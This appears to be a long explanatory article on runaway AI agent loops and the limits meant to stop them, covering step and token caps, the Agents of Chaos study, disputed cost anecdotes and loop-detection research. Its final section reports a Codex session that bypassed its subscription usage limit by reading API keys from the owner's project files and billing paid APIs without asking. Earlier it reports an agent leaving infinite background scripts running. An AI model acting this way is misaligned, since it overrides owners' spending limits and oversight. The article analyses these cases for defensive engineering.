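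A limit on depth does not cap the number of runs at each level. Bubble, a service for building apps without writing code, lets customers limit how many times in a row a workflow can schedule itself or another workflow. With a limit of ten, Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection* would not stop a workflow that starts 1,000 others, because they are all at the same depth. If every run starts two more, ten levels produce 2,046 runs. The same arithmetic would apply to agents that can start other agents.

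### What a limit costs when the task is long

A step limit can stop an agent that simply has a lot to do, as well as one that is stuck. Bolin noted that one user request to Codex can lead to hundreds of tool calls. A limit of 25 super-steps would end such a task early, and the user might lose the work already done, because LangGraph's error does not return the partial result unless the program has been saving it along the way. LangChain's coding agent uses *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* to reject any limit below 25, on the grounds that a lower one would break valid runs.

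Suppose an operator runs 1,000 tasks. Of these, 949 finish within 20 model calls, 50 need 200 calls, and one loops forever. At the cached prices in the earlier example, 20 calls cost $0.36 and 250 calls cost $9.26. Lowering the limit from 250 calls to 20 would save $8.90 on the looping run, but it would cut off the 50 long tasks after the operator had spent $18 on them. The higher limit is better here. The answer would change if loops were more common, or if each turn could do damage, such as sending an email to a customer.

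Ordinary software has the same problem. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used to stop each run of its workflow service after 1,024 steps. It has since raised the default limit to 10,000 steps, with a maximum of 25,000, to allow longer and more complex runs (*Workflows step limit increased to 25,000 steps per instance*, 2026).

Programmers can make a limit less disruptive by changing what happens when a run reaches it. OpenAI's kit can return a prepared answer instead of an error. With LangGraph, a program can save its state after each super-step and resume from there with a higher limit. If a person decides whether to resume, the limit becomes a point for review, though this takes some of that person's attention. The limit no longer stops the run if the program resumes automatically.

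The forum user who answered nirgi recommended setting limits on model and tool calls based on what the product needs, and keeping the super-step limit five to ten times higher than any normal run requires. The call limits end a run cleanly, and the super-step limit is meant to catch bugs. Other software varies the limit by task. Bernstein's *Explicit max_turns on task create* describes a tool for running coding agents that allows more turns for complex tasks and fast models. This requires estimating a task's difficulty before the agent starts, so the tool also lets users set the number themselves.

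A token limit tracks cost more closely than a turn limit. The Strands Agents kit can apply a soft cap to the total tokens an agent reads and writes in a run. In the earlier example, where the context starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 per turn, a cap of one million tokens read would stop the agent after 36 turns. An agent that starts with 100,000 tokens would stop after nine. A turn limit would allow both agents the same number of turns, even though the second costs far more per turn at first.

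Hou and colleagues want frameworks to apply a default budget to the entire feedback path, including any agents it calls, and to warn programmers about cycles that no limit covers. If a sub-agent uses 60 turns of a shared budget of 100, only 40 remain, even if the main agent restarts it. A stuck sub-agent could still use up the turns that others need, so a programmer might also want to cap each sub-agent's share.

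## Agents that keep each other talking and leave processes running

Fourteen of the 68 loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed were conversations between agents with no turn limit. Their scanner only read code, so it couldn't show what two agents do when nobody stops them. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up such a conversation between live agents in *Agents of Chaos*. The agents ended it themselves after about an hour, but they left running the background programs they had started along the way, some of which had no stopping condition.

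### Six agents with email, chat and a shell

The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat and email, stores the model's notes and lets it run commands. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine and an owner who set up and controlled the agent. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents by email and on the chat service Discord, and tried to make them misbehave.

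An agent that only answers messages stops when the messages stop, but OpenClaw can also start an agent's turn without a message. A heartbeat wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to go through a checklist, and a cron job runs a task at set times. The agents rarely used either unless their owners told them to, and cron jobs often failed until an upgrade partway through the study.

The researchers gave the agents unrestricted use of the command line and let strangers message them, which OpenClaw's security advice warns against. They wanted to find out which failures were possible, so the study doesn't estimate how common they are.

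### A false alarm, then a real loop

The idea for the test came from a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut down Flux. In fact, a user had been prompting the agents to write more every few messages. An automatic monitor could raise the same false alarm if it counted messages between two agents without checking whether a person had prompted them.

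The researchers then tried to produce a loop on purpose. One of them, who owned neither agent, set up a relay between Ash and Flux. Each agent had to comment on the other's latest message and then ask it something new. Because every reply had to include a question for the other agent, the conversation had no natural end.

Ash and Flux exchanged messages for about an hour on February 8. They started with a question about how agents coordinate, then designed a coordination protocol and saved it as a reusable skill. Then they shut down the cron jobs that had kept the relay going. Finishing the protocol may have given them a reason to stop, but Shapira and colleagues don't say whether it did.

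The researchers first reported that the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Their revised report, which links to the raw logs, gives one hour and no token count. On the home page of *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira (2026) describes how the team had Claude Code check the case studies against those logs. The page gives February 17 as the end of the study, nine days after the relay began, so the nine-day figure may have counted the time until the study ended. At the input price of Claude Fable 5.2, 60,000 tokens would cost only about 48 cents.

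In another test, a researcher asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux received its own messages back through the shared channel and treated them as coming from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code to compare itself with this copy. Ash correctly described the problem but did nothing about it. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.

### Background jobs with no end

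The researchers also tried to trap Ash in a loop on its own. They asked it to check its files for recent changes and keep checking until there were none. Ash waited longer between checks each time, concluded after about three minutes that the files were stable, and stopped.

Next, the researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor the same file for staleness, so that each check would change the file being checked. Ash started two shell scripts that ran in infinite loops, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill later. It left the two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

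A step limit on Ash would not have stopped these scripts, because Ash needed only a few steps to start them and they then ran without it. On Unix, a process is an orphan if the program that started it has exited. By default, the operating system lets an orphan keep running, and somebody has to know it exists before they can stop it.

Ash's scripts used processor time but no tokens. A background job that calls a model also costs money. During the relay, Flux had created a cron job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. If a job like that woke an agent every five minutes with a context of 10,000 tokens, it would run 288 times and read 2.88 million tokens a day. That would cost about $23 a day at Fable 5.2's uncached price, even if no message arrived.

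Errors may not end such a job either. Swarms, a kit for building agents, logs a scheduled task's failure and tries the task again at the next scheduled time. Earlier versions shut down the whole schedule after one error without telling the programmer. The newer behavior makes sense for a nightly report, which shouldn't disappear because of one network fault, but it also keeps retrying a task that can never succeed. Swarms counts consecutive errors, so a programmer could stop a job after ten in a row. That rule would not stop a job like Flux's, which succeeds every time it finds no messages.

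Ordinary instructions can also be open-ended. One agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept replying to emails it had already answered. The researchers first told it to devise its own way of tracking replies, and eventually restricted it to unread emails. Doug and Mira, asked to remember their conversations with a researcher, each created a history file that grew with every message and had no maximum size.

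Background work can do more damage when it piles up. In *Agent stacked parallel VPS deploys → CPU max → hosting probation*, a post on Cursor's forum, Densesoft_Corp reported that an agent in the Cursor code editor had started several deployments at once on a rented server. The deployments used all the server's processing power, and the hosting company put the account on probation. This is one user's report, and someone who replied asked whether the user had let the agent run every command without approval.

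### The $47,000 conversation

The best-known story of two agents talking in circles involves a much larger bill, totaling $47,000. Four agents were researching market data when two of them began asking each other for help and clarification, and nobody noticed for 11 days. Retellings have added dozens of details, but they lead back to a single article.

Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, traces the incident to a post on Medium that the news site Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. Rapid Flow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* identifies the original as an article by the engineer Teja Kusireddy that Towards AI published. According to ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), the incident happened at GetOnStack, a company that was developing a product to prevent such loops.

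A Stackforce profile that appears to be Kusireddy's lists him as a founding engineer at GetOnStack since August 2025, with work on agent budgets and loop detection, so he seems to have had a commercial interest in the story. The story could still be true, since an expensive failure is a good reason to build a product. But PolicyLayer, another company selling controls for agents, found no named victim and no conventional post-mortem, and its page *Runaway Tool Loops* marks the incident as only partly verified.

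The published numbers also don't add up:

| Period | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Week 1 | $127 |
| Week 2 | $891 |
| Week 3 | $6,240 |
| Week 4 | $18,400 |
| Sum of the four weeks | $25,658 |
| Reported total | $47,000 |

The missing $21,342 is 45% of the total. In *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working*, Okodi attributes it to infrastructure and computing costs that the original article didn't list, but gives no evidence. ZenML puts the whole $47,000 within four weeks, which would rule out another possible explanation, a fifth week of charges.

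The dates are also hard to reconcile. If the loop took up the last 11 of the 28 days, it began on day 18 and, on the weekly figures, could have cost at most $24,640, the total for weeks 3 and 4. The sevenfold rise from week 1 to week 2 would have come before the loop and must have had another cause. ZenML's summary describes a separate failure that could explain much of that rise, though it may have involved a different system. Agents loaded entire sets of documentation for every request, and a system expected to cost $30 a day cost $1,350.

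The spending rate itself is possible. A bill of $18,400 a week is about $1.83 a minute. At $3 per million input tokens, which Anhaia lists as the price of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a call with 200,000 input tokens costs 60 cents, so about three such calls a minute would produce that bill. With only 20,000 input tokens per call, the agents would have to make about 30 calls a minute, which is very fast for two agents taking turns. So either the conversation had grown extremely long or several conversations were looping at once.

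Later writers made the story more specific than its source. Anhaia notes that the original mentions four LangChain agents but not their roles, and that Tech Startups added the labels research, analysis, verification and summary. Okodi says the roles in its version are illustrative, but Rapid Flow Automation and PolicyLayer describe an argument between an analyzer and a verifier as fact.

These additions matter for choosing a remedy. In Anhaia's account, the verifier makes nearly the same request in every round, and Anhaia concludes that a duplicate check would have caught the loop in the second round. But *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, Data Party THU's condensed repost of the original, reports only an endless conversation. Without the messages, nobody can tell whether they were similar enough for such a check to work.

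An engineer's report of a costly loop between agents is believable because the mechanism is ordinary. Hou and colleagues found code that permits it, and Shapira and colleagues cite earlier research that found circular exchanges in seven multi-agent frameworks. The $47,000, the 11 days and the weekly figures all depend on one person's account, so they are a poor basis for estimating what a typical loop costs.

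Claims about what would have prevented the loss need the same caution. Rapid Flow Automation argues that a $50 spending cap would have ended the loop in minutes, and at the rate reported for week 4, it would have taken about 27 minutes. But a $50 cap on the whole system would also have halted it in the first week, when it spent $127, apparently on normal work, so the cap would have to apply to each conversation.

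### Email, packets and programs that copy themselves

Software without language models has produced endless exchanges for decades. Suppose two people go on holiday and both set their email accounts to reply automatically. A reply from one account triggers a reply from the other, and the exchange can continue until one of the owners returns. Both accounts are doing exactly what their owners asked, as Ash and Flux did.

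Email software prevents this mainly by marking automatic messages. An automatic reply has a header line that identifies it as automatic to mail programs, and programs that follow the standard don't send automatic replies to messages with this mark. Mail servers send delivery-failure notices with an empty return address, so a notice that can't be delivered doesn't cause another notice. Many automatic responders also keep a list of people they have answered and wait several days before answering the same person again, which helps when the other program ignores the mark.

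A different email loop occurs when two accounts forward everything to each other, so that a single message circulates between them. Each server that handles the message adds a line to its header. These lines provide a hop count, a record of how many times the message has been passed on, and a server can reject a message that has too many of them.

Internet packets also carry a limit on how many times they can be forwarded. Routers use tables to choose where to send a packet next, and after a cable fails, two routers may briefly each list the other as the next step. Without a limit, a packet caught between them would circle forever. The sender therefore gives each packet a number, often 64, and every router subtracts one and discards the packet if the result is zero. If 1,000 packets a second enter the loop with 60 hops left, the routers make at most 60,000 transfers a second between them.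 That may still congest the link, but the traffic can't keep growing because each trapped packet is soon discarded.

Ethernet, the usual technology for wired local networks, has no hop count. If someone connects its switches in a ring, messages addressed to every machine can circulate and multiply until the network is unusable. Switches commonly avoid this by exchanging information about their connections and disabling enough links to break every ring.

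Loops can also multiply processes. A fork bomb is a program that starts copies of itself, each of which starts more. If each copy starts two others and then exits, the twentieth round has more than a million copies. Operating systems can limit how many processes a user runs at once. The limit has to be low enough that an administrator can still log in and kill the copies.

A process limit doesn't stop a single process from running forever. Engineers handle that case with an expiry time, after which the system stops a job or withdraws its permission unless something renews it. The leases in the AWS outage worked this way.

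### When every message is new text

These remedies work without interpreting the messages, which is a great advantage with agents. A circuit breaker or backoff would do nothing in a conversation where every call succeeds, because both respond to failures. Checking for repeated content is also unreliable. Anhaia's detector, which stops a run if the same tool request appears twice, would miss a reworded request.

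Rapid Flow Automation also recommends flagging very similar messages. That could catch agents that paraphrase the same request, but probably not Ash and Flux, whose conversation moved on to new ideas and produced a protocol. Their owner hadn't asked for a protocol, and whether that hour was wasted depends on what he wanted.

Marking messages works only if code acts on the mark. Discord had labeled Flux's messages with Flux's own user ID, but the model misinterpreted the label. The program around the model could have dropped those messages before they reached it. The email rule is too strict for messages between different agents, however, because people often build several agents to work together, while an exchange of automatic holiday replies is useless. An owner could instead use the mark to allow agents fewer replies to each other than to people.

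Agents also need a way to say nothing. When a researcher pressured Ash to leave a Discord server, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but still responded whenever someone new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash could not filter incoming messages or halt its own processing. If two agents must answer every message, they will keep answering each other's goodbyes. When an OpenClaw heartbeat finds nothing that needs attention, the agent returns a fixed phrase that the program discards. The same option in a conversation would let either agent end it.

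Hop counts need a small change to work for agents. A forwarded email remains the same message, so its count keeps rising, but an agent's reply is a new message and would start at zero. The program delivering messages would have to copy the count from the message that prompted the reply and add one. With a limit of 20 messages, two agents would take ten turns each. If each agent's context grows as in the earlier cost example, they would read 290,000 tokens, which would cost $2.32 without caching. A limit of 200 messages would raise the cost to about $95.

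A hop count can fail to carry over when an agent starts a new conversation or a scheduled job wakes it. Tech for Dev's *400 Million Tokens Burned Overnight*, an unverified account, describes a loop that kept opening new sessions. Each session stayed within its token budget, but loading the instructions for each one used tens of thousands of tokens. Limiting the request rate only slowed the token use. The hop count and token budget have to be tied to the original task and passed to everything it starts, including scheduled jobs.

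Like Bubble's limit on recursion, a hop count restricts only the length of a chain, so the task also needs a cap on total messages. Rapid Flow Automation routes all messages through a supervising agent, which provides one place to count them. Loops can still occur because the supervisor can keep passing the same task between two agents, although Rapid Flow Automation describes them as impossible under this design.

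Process limits work unchanged for agents, since the operating system counts processes the same way whoever started them. A low limit might have prevented the buildup of parallel deployments that Densesoft_Corp reported. It would not have stopped Ash's two scripts, and even ten files, at two scripts each, would have needed only about 20.

Expiry times suit those scripts and Flux's cron job better. Nous Research's *Cron Internals* describes an agent scheduler in which "30m" runs a task once, after 30 minutes, while "every 30m" runs it repeatedly, so a model that leaves out "every" creates a job that ends by itself. The scheduler could also refuse any repeating job that has no end date. With a 24-hour expiry, the five-minute polling job from the earlier example could cost at most $23 before someone had to renew it.

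A person or a separate program should renew each job after checking that it is still needed, because an agent that can renew its own jobs may do so as readily as it created them. Ash had unrestricted use of the command line, so it could also have started scripts outside any scheduler. To cover those, the owner would have to set the expiry on the virtual machine or on the account that runs the agent's commands, where the agent can't change it. Some background jobs should run permanently, such as one that watches for break-ins, and an expiry would turn those off unless someone remembered to renew them.

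## The ledger agent: repeating an action that cannot succeed

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultants, describes an accounting agent that ran up a cloud bill of about $50,000 in less than an hour. A 24-hour expiry would have come too late to prevent this. Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), published on the news site Help Net Security, brought the case to a wider audience.

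In *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, Churchill (2026) retells how a global financial services company used the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger and let it read and write internal billing databases directly. The agent came across a corrupted null, a marker that normally stands for a missing value, and called a formatting tool to handle the record. The tool failed, and the agent tried repeatedly to force a correction. No attacker was involved, but the agent made more than 15,000 paid calls and disrupted live transactions before anyone caught it.

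### What the figures imply

Fifteen thousand calls in an hour is more than four a second, and at $50,000 in total, the calls cost an average of about $3.30 each. One agent taking one turn at a time is unlikely to have produced both figures. At the uncached price of Claude Fable 5.2, $3.30 buys more than 400,000 tokens of input, and a model can't read that much and reply in a quarter of a second. If each call took five seconds, about 21 would have to be in progress at any moment.

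So the agent may have made many attempts in parallel, or one decision by the model may have triggered many paid calls, for instance through a script that ran expensive database queries. Churchill describes each attempt as a burst of paid calls, which would fit the second explanation. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because a step limit would count such a script as a single step.

Churchill doesn't identify the company, the model or the kind of call, and writes that the article adds no names or figures to those already published. The article also omits what limits the company had set, what stopped the agent and how the loop disrupted transactions. The agent could have written wrong values, locked records that other programs needed or overloaded a database, and only an overload would resemble a retry storm. The case has a better source than the $47,000 conversation because Mandiant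 investigates incidents professionally, but outsiders can't check it because it is anonymous.

### One bad record, many workers

Ordinary software can also get stuck on a single bad record. Many systems put jobs in a queue, and worker programs take them one at a time. The queue keeps each job until a worker confirms that it has finished, so a crash doesn't lose the job. If a worker loses power, the queue gives its job to another worker, which usually succeeds. But if the job contains data that crashes the program, the next worker crashes too. Engineers call such a job a poison message. If the queue keeps putting the job back at the front, the job can disable every worker.

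Google's policy with blank fields had much the same effect on Service Control in June 2025. GitHub's runners got stuck repeatedly trying to take revoked jobs, but they didn't crash.

The usual remedy is a dead-letter queue, named after the post office department for undeliverable mail. The system counts how many times it has handed out each message. After a set number of failures, say five, it moves the message to this separate queue, where a person can examine it, and the workers carry on with the rest.

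Unlike a crashing worker, which does the same thing with a message every time, the ledger agent could try something new. It might have found the missing value in another database, so a second or third attempt was reasonable. A dead-letter queue for an agent would therefore have to count failed attempts on each record, even when the requests differ. If each attempt had been one call, five attempts would have cost about $17.

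This requires the program around the model to identify which record a call concerns, which it may be unable to do if the agent has free access to a database. Setting a record aside can also leave the ledger's totals wrong until somebody deals with that record. If the formatting tool had broken, every record would have failed, and an agent with 10,000 records and five attempts at each would have made 50,000 calls, more than three times as many as in the real case. A circuit breaker that stopped the run after 20 failed records in a row would have cut that to 100.

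### Temporary and permanent errors

Waiting and sending the same request again may resolve a temporary error but won't resolve a permanent one. AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures*, a guide for agent developers, classifies throttling by a model provider and brief unavailability as temporary, and invalid inputs, failed logins and missing permissions as permanent. Programmers should sort errors when they occur, retry only the temporary ones, and allow fewer and slower retries for rate limits than for other temporary errors.

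AWS recommends two retry budgets. One caps retries within a single agent run. The other is a circuit breaker that all runs share, because 1,000 agents with three retries each can still send 3,000 extra requests. When the retries run out, the program should switch to another method or ask a person.

The advice is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software because a "permanent" error is permanent only if the request stays the same, and an agent can change the request. If a tool rejects a date in the wrong format, the model can rewrite the date and succeed. AWS suggests similar repairs, such as refining the prompt when a model's output fails a check or substituting another tool when a tool call fails. The ledger agent's attempts to force a correction might have looked like such repairs, at least for the first few calls. Repairs therefore need a limit separate from the one on identical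 retries.

Better error messages would help too. If a tool returns only "formatting failed", neither the model nor the program around it can tell whether to wait, change the request or give up. The message "record 4471 has no amount, and formatting cannot supply one" makes it clear that waiting won't help. The tool could also return a code that makes the program set the record aside without calling the model.

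Some errors don't fit neatly into either group. For example, another system might fill in the missing amount overnight, so the record would fail all day and succeed the next morning. A person or a scheduled job can send such records from the dead-letter queue back to the main one, which uses much less compute than having an agent retry them all day.

### Why backoff would only slow the loop

Backoff helps when waiting might fix the problem, but waiting doesn't repair a corrupted value. If the waits double from one second up to a cap of 20 seconds, with no jitter, a program makes about 184 attempts in the first hour, which cost about $600 at $3.30 each. The program still reaches 15,000 attempts and a bill of about $50,000, but it takes three and a half days.

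Those extra days would be valuable if someone were watching, since a person is much more likely to notice a loop in three days than in an hour. But backoff in a client library might not have slowed the ledger agent at all, because the library would treat each new correction from the model as a first attempt.

A circuit breaker could have missed the loop for a similar reason. The company was billed for the calls, so many of them probably completed without an error, and a breaker on the paid service would not have tripped. A breaker on the formatting tool would have had failures to count if the agent kept using that tool.

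Churchill argues for a spending cap that the program checks before every paid call. A cap of $500 would have stopped the ledger agent after about 150 calls, or 36 seconds. If 21 calls were in progress when the agent reached the cap, they could have added about $70. An alert would have been much less useful. InfoQ (2026) points out that teams that rely on spending alerts find out about a runaway agent when the invoice arrives, but they can detect it while it is running if they monitor its actions.

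An agent can still make a damaging change to a ledger within a small budget. Churchill would let such an agent propose corrections but have a person or a second check apply them. That would have protected the live transactions even if the cap had failed.

### Why models repeat themselves

AutoGPT, an early open-source agent that became popular in 2023, often got stuck repeating the same steps. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classified failures in more than 1,600 records of agents at work in seven systems. Step repetition was the most common of the 14 failure types, at 15.7%, according to Meiklejohn's summary in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026). In another 12.4%, the agents didn't recognize when to stop.

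Newer models still repeat steps. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to agents that investigate faults, and step repetition was again the most common failure, with 86 instances for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash. However, repetition appeared in 71% of Gemini's successful runs and only 59% of its failed ones, so some of it is evidently a normal part of investigating a problem.

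The most direct evidence on causes comes from Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*. They define a repeat as a tool call that matches an earlier one and returns the same result. In symbols, if xₜ is the call and result at step t, then step t is a repeat when

xₜ = xᵢ for some earlier step i.

In one example, an agent had to count groups of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same location each time because it had not marked that server as visited. The search was sensible, but the agent should have marked the server right after finding it, and it did so only later in the run.

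Losing the record of an action makes repetition much more likely. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, two versions of the context at each of 300 points where it was about to choose its next action. The model repeated its last call 3.3% of the time when the call and its result were in the context, and 48.8% of the time when both were deleted. Compaction can delete such records. When the agent's program summarized any history longer than about 4,000 tokens, the share of runs with at least one repeat rose from 29.0% to 57.3%.

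That could have contributed to the ledger loop. If each of the 15,000 calls had added 1,000 tokens to one conversation, it would have reached 15 million tokens, and a program with a million-token window would have had to summarize or restart it many times. If a summary left out the failed corrections, the model could have tried them again. We don't know whether this happened.

But a complete record doesn't prevent every loop. In about a quarter of the runs with summaries, the model repeated a call that was still in its context word for word. Summaries that listed the actions already taken didn't help much either, with repeats in 52% to 63% of runs. The researchers also examined a separate set of points where the agent had looped, comparing the probabilities the model gave to the repeated action and to the action that later broke the loop. The action that broke the loop had the higher probability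 at 49.6% of these points, about the rate expected by chance.

An unchanged result may also lead a model to repeat an action. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) describes an agent that tried to open a mechanical puzzle. When it failed to move a joint, its next observation matched the last one, so it had no new reason to try another joint. A formatting tool that returns the same error every time would have a similar effect. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), which examines coding agents, suggests that they also open the same file or run nearly the same search again because they can't tell whether the last call settled their question.

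Training can reduce repetition. Chen and colleagues paired each repeated action with the first later action that broke the loop, then trained the model to prefer the action that broke it. After training, Qwen3-8B repeated a call in 6.1% of runs, down from 57.3%, and took about five steps per task instead of 15. It solved almost the same share of tasks, 25.9% compared with 25.1% before. At points where it had previously looped, it ended the task 24% of the time, up from 3.6%, but chose the recorded action that had broken the loop no more often than before. Much of this model's reduction in steps therefore seems to come from giving up sooner. That would have been an improvement for the ledger agent, provided it reported the failure instead of entering a made-up amount. The larger Qwen3-32B solved more tasks after training, 44.8% compared with 37.7% before.

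These percentages probably don't carry over to the strongest commercial agents, because the models tested are smaller or older, and a limit of 4,000 tokens is far below a window of a million. But deleting the record has such a large effect that it would be surprising if bigger models were immune.

### What loop detectors compare

A loop detector checks for repetition while an agent runs. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, treats itself as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. Researchers use other rules, some to classify finished runs and some to step in during a run. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) compares only the tool and its arguments. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) compares the action and the state of the environment. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) describes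 several detectors, the simplest of which compares each action with the previous one.

| Detector | What has to match | When it counts as repetition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Action and result | Four times in a row |
| Chen and colleagues | Tool call and result | Second time, anywhere in the run |
| *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* | Tool and arguments | Three turns in a row |
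| *Stop Going in Circles* | State and action | Third time, anywhere in the run |
| *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* | Action | Twice in a row |

All of these can miss a loop in which the model keeps changing its request. Suppose the formatting tool rejects record 4471 because the amount is missing. The agent fills in 0, then 0.00, then a blank, then "unknown", and gets the same error each time. No two calls match, so OpenHands' rule wouldn't stop the agent even after 15,000 attempts. A detector that counted errors per record would stop it at the fourth attempt. But that detector could also fail if it compared the full text of the errors and the tool included a timestamp in each one.

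The opposite mistake is to stop an agent that is polling, or repeatedly checking whether something has finished. Suppose an agent starts a set of tests that takes 20 minutes and checks the status once a minute, getting the reply "running" each time. Under OpenHands' rule, the agent counts as stuck at the fourth check, 16 minutes before the tests finish. If the reply included the percentage completed, the results would differ and the rule wouldn't apply. Including the elapsed time would also make every reply different, but then the rule wouldn't catch tests that had frozen. A safer design gives the agent a single command that waits until the tests finish or a deadline passes, so the agent doesn't need to poll.

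Looser matching catches more reworded repeats. The detector in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* also looks for recurring patterns of actions and for stretches of behavior that are similar but not identical, which might have caught the ledger agent. But it could also flag an agent making the same correct change to 30 files, which may be why the detector only warns the model that it might be repeating itself and suggests a different approach.

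A warning leaves the stuck model to decide what to do next. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the agent had to reflect on what had gone wrong whenever it got stuck, and the share of runs with repeats fell only from 57.3% to 55.3%. They also tried a blocker that returned the earlier result instead of executing a repeated call. With the blocker, the model still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without it. Blocking can save the cost of the tool call, but not the cost of the model's turn. To end the loop, the program has to stop the run or take the task away from the model.

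Stopping at the first sign of repetition would be too strict. In three sets of tasks in *Stop Going in Circles*, 159 runs contained repeated steps, and 24 of them (15%) succeeded. The share ranged from 3 of 64 runs in a map-reading task to 14 of 44 in a simulated household. The paper therefore treats repetition as a sign that the agent needs help. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 52% of the runs in which it repeated a call, so stopping each run at its first repeat would have stopped more successful runs than failed ones.

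Chen and colleagues found that runs with repeats failed more often than runs without them for all six models they compared. This doesn't prove that repeating caused the failures. Hard tasks probably lead to both repeats and failures, and a longer run has more chances to contain a repeat.

### What would count as progress

*ProcCtrlBench* gives more weight to weak progress than to repetition itself, and notes that a long run isn't necessarily bad. Progress is easy to measure in small, artificial worlds like those in *OdysseyArena* (2026), where a program can record the exact state after every action. One task has lights to switch on, and another has software packages to update. The paper's "loop ratio" is the share of actions that belong to immediate repetitions with no progress on the task.

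The number of anomalies resolved would have been an obvious measure of the ledger agent's progress. If the program had stopped the run after 50 paid calls without a newly resolved anomaly, the agent would have halted after about 12 seconds and $170 at the average rate and price, however often it reworded its requests. The rule also wouldn't stop an agent that was successfully making the same kind of correction to hundreds of records.

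The agent could make the number rise without doing the work. It could delete the corrupted record or write a zero into it, and either would make the anomaly disappear. The program would then record progress while the ledger got worse. The check should therefore rely on something the agent can't edit, such as a bank statement.

Many tasks have no such number. A coding agent may read 30 files before it changes anything, and a useful change can break several tests before it fixes them. If the program counted passing tests, it might stop the agent partway through a useful change. It could instead count how many results differ from anything the agent has already seen. An agent that got the same error 50 times would score zero, but one that read irrelevant files would score well until it ran out of them.

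A practical compromise is to limit how many calls an agent can make between results confirmed by something other than the agent, and to have a person look at the run when it reaches that limit. The right limit depends on the work. Fifty calls is generous for a ledger in which most records take two or three, but a programmer hunting a rare bug might reasonably allow several hundred.

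## The Codex session that went around its usage limit

A cap on an agent's calls limits only the calls that go through the program that counts them. In July 2026, a session of OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote scripts that called paid services directly, so the usage limit on its owner's subscription didn't apply to those calls. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (dev112, 2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, describes the incident and includes billing figures and excerpts from the session.

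### What the session did

dev112 had split a large job, the analysis of images and videos, among ten Codex sessions that ran unattended on a ChatGPT subscription. Each session had instructions to keep working until its batch was complete. The instructions banned the ChatGPT website but didn't mention OpenAI's API, which the company bills separately by the token.

The status line shows that the session ran in goal mode, in which Codex starts the model again after every turn until the goal is met. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* reports a gap of 0.03 seconds between turns. In the company's archive of 3,808 sessions, the 52 in goal mode used half of all input tokens, though people probably choose the mode for their longest jobs.

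dev112 gives this order of events:

1. The session used up its subscription allowance. Codex displayed a message offering more credits for sale or a fresh start on July 25.
2. The session wrote several Python scripts to do the remaining analysis through the API. They took an access key from the settings file of dev112's own application.
3. It checked that it could find OpenAI's API on the network and sent six items as a pilot.
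4. While it waited for those replies, it wrote the script for the next stage, which would refuse to start until all 1,367 results from the previous stage existed.

The scripts could also use a second key from the same file to send work to Google's Gemini models, and Google billed for some calls too. dev112 first wrote that the file was in the session's working folder, then corrected this to the project's top folder, several levels up. The session had therefore gone outside its own folder to use the file.

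OpenAI's billing export lists 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens on July 19 (UTC), all through one key, at a cost of about $453. That averages 32,000 tokens and 24 cents per request. The organization's bill for July came to $812.47, although dev112 had set a limit of $600. The session's full cost was higher, but dev112 couldn't tell by how much because the session and the application used the same Gemini key.

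### What the records support

This is one user's account, though a well-documented one. OpenAI's support staff confirmed only the general point that if a script started by Codex uses an API key it has read, OpenAI bills the calls as API use. They closed the first case without a refund. An OpenAI employee later apologized on the forum and closed the thread because the company was reviewing the incident internally.

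dev112 found none of the paid calls in Codex's request log and learned about them from the billing dashboard. The scripts ran as separate processes, so Codex would have recorded that it ran a script but not what the script sent. In a later reply, however, dev112 wrote that the log for the time of the incident had already rotated out. The empty log is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, although the explanation for it is sound. The session's transcript did mention API responses, so somebody reading it that day could have noticed.

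The order of events is less certain. In the excerpts, code from one of the scripts appears in the first 17 lines of the transcript, and the usage-limit message appears at the end, more than 4,400 lines later. The model that wrote the scripts also ran on the subscription allowance, so the session needed some allowance left to write them. The session may have started the scripts before it reached the limit, because a script suited a batch of that size. But the saved transcript begins partway through the code, so an earlier limit message could be missing from it.

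The billing data and excerpts are good evidence that the session moved work onto a paid account without asking. They don't establish that it did so because of the usage limit.

### Another route instead of another attempt

When a service refuses a retrying client's request, the client either sends it to the same service again or gives up. Backoff, retry budgets and circuit breakers all depend on that pattern. If dev112's order of events is right, the session instead moved the work to a service that would accept it. Most of the API calls presumably succeeded, so these remedies would have had few failures to respond to.

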